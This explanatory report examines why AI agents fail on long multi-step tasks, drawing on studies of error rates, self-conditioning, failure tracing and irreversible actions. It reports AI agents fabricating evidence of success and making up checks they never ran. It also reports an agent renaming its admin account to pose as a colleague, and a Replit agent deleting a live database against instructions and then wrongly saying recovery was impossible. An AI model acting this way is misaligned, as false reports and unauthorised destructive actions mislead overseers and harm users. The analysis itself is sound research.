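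Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour on the easy ones and 1 per hour on the hard ones. The average failure rate starts at 0.55 per hour. After two hours, 82% of the runs on easy tasks have survived but only 14% of those on hard tasks, so the average among the survivors is 0.23. The average falls because most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, not because the agent has become more careful.

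The average failure rate can fall even if every task becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. If the failure rate in both groups rises steadily and doubles over two hours, the average among tasks that haven't yet failed still drops from 0.55 to 0.31.

Ord suggested this explanation in a 2025 footnote, before anyone had shown that the rate falls. METR's data contain good evidence for such a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of them.

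Mittal's projections may contain the same effect. Mittal projects success of 42% over eight steps and 24% over a hundred from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is only 2%. The projections could fall this slowly if Mittal calculated success separately for each model and task and then averaged the results, because the most reliable combinations would make up nearly all the successes at a hundred steps. Mittal does not describe the calculation this way.

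A $k$ below 1 is therefore only weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce it. If the agent has completed the first 500 steps of the company's migration without a fault, the migration is probably one of the easier ones, and the company can expect fewer faults in the next 500 steps than it would have expected at the start. This holds only while the work stays the same, so 500 uploads without a fault are little evidence that the agent will choose the right day to delete the old system.

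### What human time leaves out

A time horizon cannot be converted into a number of steps, such as the migration's 1,000, because tasks that take people equally long can require very different numbers of actions from an agent. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks lasting 45 to 60 minutes for a person might need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. At an error rate of 1% per call and with no recovery, an agent would complete 92% to 96% of the document tasks but only 78% to 86% of the software tasks. Some of the mixture in difficulty may therefore come from measuring length in human time. Their average partial-credit scores follow the same pattern, falling from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

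Mittal also found that the number of steps mattered more than the amount of text a model had to read. Giving models a shortened history made success decline faster over the same number of steps, while presenting all the operations in a single message left the decline about as steep. But the shortened history also removed some of the models' own earlier work, so missing information may have contributed to the faster decline.

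Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 models, letting difficulty vary freely with human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the failure rate per extra human minute must be close to zero, which neither Ord's curve nor a Weibull curve can reproduce.

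METR also excludes much of the work in a plan of low-effort actions. It does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one problem reveals another that makes sense only given the earlier ones. Uploading 300 batches of records resembles the separate problems, even if it would take a person two days, while reconciling two definitions of "closed" across customers, orders and invoices is more like debugging.

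METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary by Ramez Naam, cites internal OpenAI data in which the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, which is the quantity the company needs. To estimate the hazard rate per step, the company could run the agent on copies of its records and measure what share of the still-correct runs go wrong at each step. This would require many steps, because an agent that made no errors in 100 uploads could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 uploads without an error.

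## Do models slip on easy steps even when they are given the plan?

If the company counts the errors in its trial uploads, it learns how often the agent goes wrong but not whether the agent slipped or misunderstood the task. To isolate slips, researchers give a model a complete plan and all the knowledge it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps.

### The running-sum experiment

In a study published in September 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The researchers therefore supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge needed to carry it out (the dictionary). In the main test, the models had to answer without reasoning first, so every answer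 was a low-effort action.

Suppose that "alone" is worth 46, "fault" −19 and "adult" 84, and that the model slips in the second turn.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | fault | −19 | 27 | 37 |
| 3 | adult | 84 | 111 | 121 |

The third answer is wrong, but the model correctly added 84 to its previous answer. The third turn is therefore a success under turn accuracy, which is the share of turns in which a model updates its total correctly. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no error so far, so this run is a failure from the second turn onwards, even if the model later corrects the total.

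Sinha and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Larger models lasted longer in both families, even though the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task required.

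Roughly a tenth of the samples broke the required answer format, an error unrelated to arithmetic. Qwen3-8B did so more often because it wrote out its working inside the answer, where the rules allowed only the total.

Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When the researchers gave them each number directly and they only had to keep the total, they did much better than on the full task, but their accuracy still fell slowly. The main difficulty is keeping a total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could maintain a counter that goes up by one each turn, over lengths at which the running sum fails. Steps that look trivial can therefore have very different error rates. For example, an agent may reliably count the batches it has uploaded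 but make mistakes in a running total of the invoices in them.

### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

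When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But even these large models became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose, which is evidence of self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same training that lets a model learn a task from a few correct examples in its instructions. Developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of wrong totals is another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so their size does not protect them from self-conditioning.

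But self-conditioning cannot cause a run's first error, so it does not explain why Qwen3-32B made its first error within 15 turns in half its runs. It matters only for plans that can still succeed after a few errors. In the migration, if the agent swapped dates in batch 301, it could become more likely to swap them in later batches, and it would have more to find and repair before the company deletes the old system.

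### Reasoning before each answer

One remedy was to let the model reason. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train these models by trial and error to get tasks right, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. A model that ignores its earlier totals has to recalculate the sum from the words, which takes longer with every turn.

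Telling ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning, although that test used artificial reasoning in the history. When asked to recheck their earlier total, Gemma3 models did better at first but filled their context sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

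Reasoning also let models carry out many steps in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. The table shows the results for leading 2025 models with reasoning, and the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent and never corrected.

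| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

At GPT-5's implied error rate, an agent would complete 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. But this test scored only the final total, so a model could correct itself before then, and the steps were no longer low-effort. Numbers in a list can also be added in any order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two small matrices without reasoning, but managed far more with it.

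Giving the agent several steps at a time does not reliably help. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer long ones, while Gemma3-12B did best with either the fewest turns or the most.

### Removing the earlier history

The other remedy, which takes less computation, is to show the model less of its history. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer it was shown, the longer it kept going without failing. *LEAD* (2026) describes an extreme version for puzzles, in which the model is given only the rules, a solution strategy and the current position, and returns one move and the next position. A system that combined a similar design with voting has completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi.

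Removing the history works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Uploading batches is similar, since the agent needs only the instructions and the number of the next batch. Reconciling two definitions of "closed" is different, because the agent has to stay consistent with its earlier decisions.

A second limit is that deleting an error from the history does not undo its effects. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using tasks such as filling in a weekly plan with meals and venues. They stopped agents at 319 points where the plan already contained a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the history essentially unchanged, the new models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history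 to show the correct value being entered but left the wrong one in the plan, the figure fell to 44%. With a truthful note about the mistake, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of honesty, because the note differed from the rewritten history in several ways, including that it came from the user and made clear that work remained. But a second test, on databases, also suggests that honesty helps. When a change had not taken effect, agents completed 45% of tasks if their history showed the failure and 28% if it showed success. For the migration, telling the agent that batch 301 has the wrong dates would be safer than hiding the mistake.

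Reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%. The new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful check removed the effect. Reasoning may have helped more in the running-sum test because a wrong total gives the model only a number to imitate, while a failed attempt gives it a whole line of argument. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat tool calls they have just seen fail, points out that clearing the context removes the bad example but also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong.

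### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months before the running-sum experiment, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used long puzzles to argue that reasoning models have a more basic weakness. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

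Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time. Models began to fail at around 8 disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had limited ability to follow logical steps and had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

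Critics blamed the limit on output for some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens a move, a full solution takes about 2,600 tokens for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. The models could generate at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not have written out every move for 13 or more disks. But the limit does not explain why they started to fail at 8 disks, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 in a 12-disk puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the Towers of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which it judged sufficient based on the lengths of Apple's outputs, and did not consider the token limit the main constraint.

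*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out another problem, which is that some of Apple's versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. But the model also failed with three pairs, and that version can be solved in 11 moves. It made its first error after only about four moves, too early for many small slips to have built up. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few examples of the puzzle in training, so the error may have been closer to a wrong decision than a slip.

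Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the plan for the Towers of Hanoi, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. That would explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference. The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that models fail to carry out a procedure they have been given. They differ over whether to call this a failure of reasoning.

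Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how a sudden collapse could come from small errors. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

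$$a = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r c^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. If $r$ is such that the model completes 99% of tasks of length 100, it will complete 68% of tasks of length 200, 25% of tasks of length 400 and fewer than 5% of tasks of length 1,000. At a constant error rate, those figures would be 98%, 96% and 90%. Accuracy can therefore collapse even though nothing about the way the model works has changed.

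The formula fitted most of about 200,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, though it failed completely in one case. It also matches the steep decline that Hou and colleagues measured. The good fit does not prove that attention is the cause, but it removes the need to assume a separate failure of reasoning.

### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the running-sum test on the leading models of 2026, so the evidence comes from related tests. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. It still describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Towers of Hanoi once the solution becomes longer than a model can keep track of.

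*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on written arithmetic procedures, such as "add the first two numbers, then subtract the second from the result". Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model with over a trillion parameters, lost more than 55 percentage points. Accuracy fell by another 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

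These averages include some very weak models, and the steps did not always stay easy. Some procedures multiplied or divided repeatedly, and Panda and colleagues deliberately kept cases that led to infinite or undefined results. Accuracy was only 63% after five steps, which also suggests that length was not the only problem.

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) used an even simpler task, asking more than 100 model variants, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to count a row of identical letters. Each model counted accurately up to some limit, then suddenly gave answers that were far off, often round numbers such as 500. Versions of the same model with reasoning used several times as many tokens but were little more accurate, and some were less accurate. GPT-5.4 mini also counted less accurately when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem at the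 same time, so an agent may lose track of routine work while making a hard decision.

Counting a long row in one go is much harder for a model than adding one to a written total, which the Qwen3 models did reliably. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* had the models update the count turn by turn, whereas Dai and Fan asked only for the final number. *Debugging code world models* (2026) provides further evidence that writing down intermediate results helps. It tested whether models that predict what a program will do could track how a series of swaps rearranged five items. Accuracy fell sharply over sequences of up to 128 steps, mostly because the models wrote down a wrong swap. When they received the correct swaps and wrote out the full arrangement after each one, they kept track for hundreds of steps.

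The same applies to agents. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent had to follow a chain of 120 links and add up the values it found. When it could see every value but had no running total, it succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and the failures were mistakes in the final addition. Methods that kept an orderly running result avoided this problem. For the migration, the agent could save the invoice total to a file after every batch, which would add one low-effort step per batch.

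Some 2026 models therefore still have these weaknesses, but none of these tests measures how often the strongest models slip on an easy step. Their error rate is probably lower than in 2025, because METR's time horizons are unlikely to have grown so much unless agents slipped less or recovered more often.

### Steps that an agent can correct

The running-sum task is long and repetitive like the migration, but it gives the model no sign of a mistake. After a bad upload in the migration, the old and new systems would show different invoice totals, while the running-sum task has no second total to compare. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores self-correction. They also say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. It may not even be necessary, because an agent that slips often can still finish if it repairs the damage.

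Agents repair many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from an average of 72% of errors in successful runs and 38% in unsuccessful ones. Among pairs of errors in the same run, they recovered from the later error 76% of the time when both errors were of the same type and 48% of the time when the types differed. They may have learnt from the earlier correction, or some types of error may be easier to correct than others.

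A model's ability to avoid errors also does not fully predict its ability to correct them. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend a program step by step, with automatic tests and one chance to fix each failure. GPT-5 got furthest and recovered most often, but some smaller models recovered well without getting particularly far. A running-sum score could therefore underrate such a model on tasks where it can see and undo its errors.

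Self-conditioning also seems to occur outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough, and they include runs in which an early error led to a bad plan, which would be a wrong decision rather than a slip.

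Real agents can also use ordinary software for much of their repetitive work. Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write programs to solve the kind of tasks in their study. The migration agent could write one script to upload all 300 batches. It would then have one chance to make a mistake instead of 300, but a mistake in the script could swap the dates in every batch. The agent would still have to run the script on the right files, and it could not use the script to answer a department that asks where its data has gone.

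## Where do long runs go wrong, and does anyone notice?

The running-sum test and the puzzles leave a model almost nothing to decide, so they cannot show whether slips or wrong decisions ruin more real runs. Finding that out requires reading the records of failed runs and working out what caused each failure, which several groups did in 2026. Most blame false beliefs and bad choices more often than slips, and they find that agents often had the information to correct an error but did not use it.

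### Tracing a failure to its origin

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

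Renaming the account was a wrong decision, and sending the message to the wrong person was probably a slip. The 81 turns of waiting added no new kind of error, since waiting is sensible after asking a colleague a question. Two of the results the agent received contained evidence of the problem, but it did not react to either.

Wang and colleagues then studied 95 other failed runs by six systems in which several AI agents work together. In 88 of them, the agents were answering questions from two standard tests of AI assistants. An annotator read the whole record of each run and identified the origin, the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. The annotator traced the wrong belief or value through the steps that reused it, up to the symptom, the step where the agents gave their failing answer or the run stopped. The annotator also noted whether anything before the symptom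 contradicted the error and, if so, how the agents responded.

In the 88 question-answering runs, the median error began 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error's start and its symptom was 67% of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected the agents' own goals, plans or beliefs, such as their idea of what a web page showed. Only two errors began in outside files or services.

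In 40 runs an agent made a wrong choice even though it had adequate information. In 25 it made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never run, and in 10 it misread or ignored a result. The other 20 failures began mostly with faulty tools, defective instructions or bad communication. In 10 runs, the managing agent passed a garbled or different question to the agents that were supposed to answer the original.

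Claude, an AI model, labeled the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample of its labels. They did compare the step Claude marked as the origin of each failure with an earlier set of human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two matched exactly in 40 of the 88 runs. Claude's step came earlier in 37, usually because the plan already contained the false assumption that the human-labeled step acted on, and later in 11.

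Many of the runs were also short. Two-thirds of the 88 came from a system whose runs had a median of nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is only the second step. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first error might not have saved them. In 25 of the 58 longer runs in the public collection that supplied most of the sample, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding program then printed an answer that no agent had given.

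### Slips and wrong decisions

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample and more reliable labels. It covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to do tasks by typing commands into a terminal. For each failed run, the labels identify the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, and classify its cause. Claude drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed every failed run.

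In 31% of the failed runs the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked, and in 24% it lacked knowledge that the task required. In only 9% the agent chose a reasonable strategy and then failed to carry it out, but that figure probably underestimates slips. In another 15% it ignored or forgot an explicit requirement, just as the migration agent forgets to put the day first in batch 301, and in 4% it misread a command's output. If all three kinds of error count as slips, they caused about 28% of the failures.

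*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) appears to contradict this. It classifies 6,967 mistakes by agents, of which 45% were execution errors, such as wrong parameters or malformed commands, and 24% were planning and strategy errors. Many of these mistakes followed from earlier ones, but even among those that did not, execution errors outnumber planning errors by roughly 1,100 to 770.

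Both results can be true, because *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts every mistake, whereas Zhao and colleagues count only the decisive mistake in each failure. Slips may be more common but easier to repair. If an agent mistypes a command, the computer usually rejects it at once and the agent can try again, but no error message appears when an agent wrongly assumes that "closed" means "paid".

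Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, also blame planning. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens short tasks by inserting steps or joining several together. In 3,132 runs, they tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. With the robot arms, for example, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 7% of the time on the longest.

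An AI judge sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories, and a person who labelled 40 of them largely agreed with it. The judge classed 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's as planning errors. But Wang, Bai and colleagues define a planning error so broadly that it includes a single wrong action by an agent with a sound plan, even a syntax error, so these figures combine slips with wrong decisions. The comparison between the two models is also uncertain, because some of the paper's captions name older models than its text does. The benchmark gives stronger evidence that longer tasks make these agents fail than it does about which kind of error is responsible.

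A long run can go wrong at a routine step. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without producing any message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared only at step 23. Printing the name of the current folder, also a routine step, would have exposed the mistake.

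False beliefs can also arise when a system separates planning from acting, as a company might do to save money on the easy steps. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines such agents on grid puzzles like Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes into place. An AI model classified 85% of failures as involving conflicting judgments about the state of the puzzle, and 31% as involving actions that did not pursue the assigned sub-goal. It attributed only 8% to poor planning or execution ability. In such a system, the plan and the actions may each make sense but still fail together because they assume different situations.

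These percentages may not apply to a plan of 1,000 steps. The failed coding runs had a median of only 27 steps. A long plan may contain many more routine steps per decision, so slips could cause a larger share of its failures.

### Early errors and gradual drift

In half of the failed coding runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had become unrecoverable, meaning the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. The median window for recovery was one step, but in 239 runs it was longer than ten.

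Some kinds of task go wrong later than others. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models as correct, neutral or wrong. In research tasks, the first error was often at step 1, where the agent made an invalid tool call or failed to find a workable search strategy. In customer service, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. A research agent has to choose its approach at once, whereas a customer can force a new decision at any time. The migration resembles customer service in this respect.

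The table shows what share of steps the annotators marked as wrong.

| Task | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | 65% | 14% |
| GAIA (web research) | 63% | 12% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 32% | 4% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 48% | 8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail through an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single one. Their labelling rule makes that hard to establish. Once an agent made an error, annotators marked every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected it, so one early error could account for most of the wrong steps in a failed run. The figures for successful runs are more informative. Successful customer service runs averaged 12.6 steps, so at an error rate of 8% the average run succeeded despite about one wrong step.

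*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) argues more directly against the idea that a single early mistake decides a run. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times. In 515 cases, the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Comparing those attempts holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant, leaving only differences in what happened during the run.

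For each task, Lee lists the usual tools, those that more than half of the successful runs used. A run's similarity to the usual path is

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|},$$

where $T$ is the set of tools that the run used and $C$ is the set of usual tools. A run that used four of five usual tools and one unusual one would score 4/6, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. There was no statistically significant difference in the first half of the run, and one appeared only at the three-quarter mark. Deviations also tended to continue. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was unusual too rose by 23 percentage points, more than doubling the ordinary rate of 18%. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents make some progress, drift away from any workable path and do not return to it, often after they have already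 found the tools they need.

Late drift does not rule out an early error, however. Lee compares only the names of tools, and an agent can make a wrong decision while using all the usual ones. GPT-5 could have typed the same commands in the right folder. Early in a run, an agent has also used few tools of any kind, so the scores can differ only slightly. An agent may also start using unusual tools because the run is already going wrong. The comparison leaves out the 65% of cases in which a model failed all three attempts, where a consistently wrong approach may be more common.

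Lee estimates that restarting the least typical third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%. The estimate is calculated from existing runs and assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do.

### Evidence that agents ignore

In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the symptom did. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In another 60 (88% of the 68), an agent received the evidence but none acted on it. The evidence was never mentioned in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

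An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by trying again or changing the plan. No response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form.

This last result partly reflects the choice of sample. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and a run is more likely to succeed if the agent's response removes the error. Zhao and colleagues also examined successful runs, and found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. A visible sign of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with such a sign, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

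That gap exaggerates how much the agents differed in attentiveness. Zhao and colleagues count a response only if it came before recovery was impossible, and in failed runs that point often came before the first visible sign of trouble, so some of these agents had nothing to respond to in time. But in 82% of the failed runs, the agent kept working after it could no longer succeed, often by repairing the wrong problem. In 26%, it claimed success and fabricated evidence for it, usually at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. A company therefore cannot treat an agent's report as proof that the migration is complete.

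A separate checker might notice more failures. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent AI judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of them. But they did not rerun the agents with such a judge, and the important evidence is easier to recognise in a run that is known to have failed.

Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each of 600 runs, without the outcome, and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its yes answers were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18% of the lost runs when given just the name of the task, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It gave a warning before the run was lost in fewer than one in ten failures.

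AI judges often miss the first error in a run, even when they can read the whole run. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, and the best one located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 66% of runs. The strongest judges tended to mark too many steps as correct.

### Where to think and when to check

Early errors are a reason to think most carefully about the decisions that later steps depend on. If the migration agent settles on the wrong meaning of "closed", it can carry out hundreds of uploads correctly and still produce false records. Extra reasoning about that choice takes little work compared with repeating the uploads.

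Reasoning would not always be enough, however. The most common decisive error in the coding runs was an unchecked assumption, and agents can often check an assumption by looking something up. The agent could open ten closed orders to see whether the customers had paid, which takes ten low-effort steps. But it would first have to realize that it should check, and an agent with a false belief has no obvious reason to reconsider it.

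Careful thought at the moment of decision would also miss evidence that does not exist yet. Of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, 32 already contained it when the error occurred. In the other 36, it appeared later, so the agents could have used it only by checking again during the run. In the migration, the first sign of a wrong definition might be an invoice total that stops matching after batch 40. The agent would have to notice the difference, trace it to the meaning of "closed", and correct every batch it had already loaded, since uploading the batch again would not help.

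## What changes when one slip cannot be undone?

The agent cannot undo the deletion of the old system during the migration, and many smaller actions are also hard or impossible to undo.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An edit to a file under version control is reversible because the software keeps every earlier version. A mistaken charge is compensatable because the agent can refund it, although the customer goes without the money in the meantime. Sending an email to the wrong person is irreversible, and so is deleting data that has no backup.

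Whether an action can be undone can depend on preparations somebody else made. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he tried it and it worked. Because an agent can be wrong about whether damage is permanent, a company should not rely on it to judge which of its actions are reversible.

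Lost secrecy is also irreversible. An agent that has renamed an account can change the name back, but it cannot make a colleague forget the change or a message that revealed the agent's intentions.

### Repeating an action that has already worked

When a step fails, an agent usually tries again. This is dangerous if the step only appeared to fail. Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge a customer. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the service had never received the request. If the agent sends the request again, the customer pays twice.

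Sah and colleagues ran each of 12 workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small open-weight models completed 84% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. The simplest method, in which the program around the model resends any failed request up to three times, produced duplicate effects in 53% of runs. With that method, the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered only 21% of the time.

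When the connection failed before the service had changed anything, resending worked 78% of the time for the two commercial models and caused no duplicates in tasks that they could otherwise complete. When the fault interrupted a change halfway through, resending never worked in the four workflows that Sah and colleagues tested. The share of errors that an agent recovers from, $c$ in the earlier arithmetic, therefore depends on where the errors occur as well as on the agent.

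These results reflect the resending rule and the services more than the models' judgment. In five of the 12 workflows, the small models' program created a duplicate every time it sent a request again, because nothing in the service prevented it. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise repeated requests, the commercial models' recovery rate rose to 97%.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let the models decide whether to retry an action when its confirmation was lost. The study covers 25,930 runs by nine models on simulated services such as billing and email, and compares each run with a hidden record of what the services did. Six leading models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs with a lost confirmation. They usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated an action in 18%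 of such runs.

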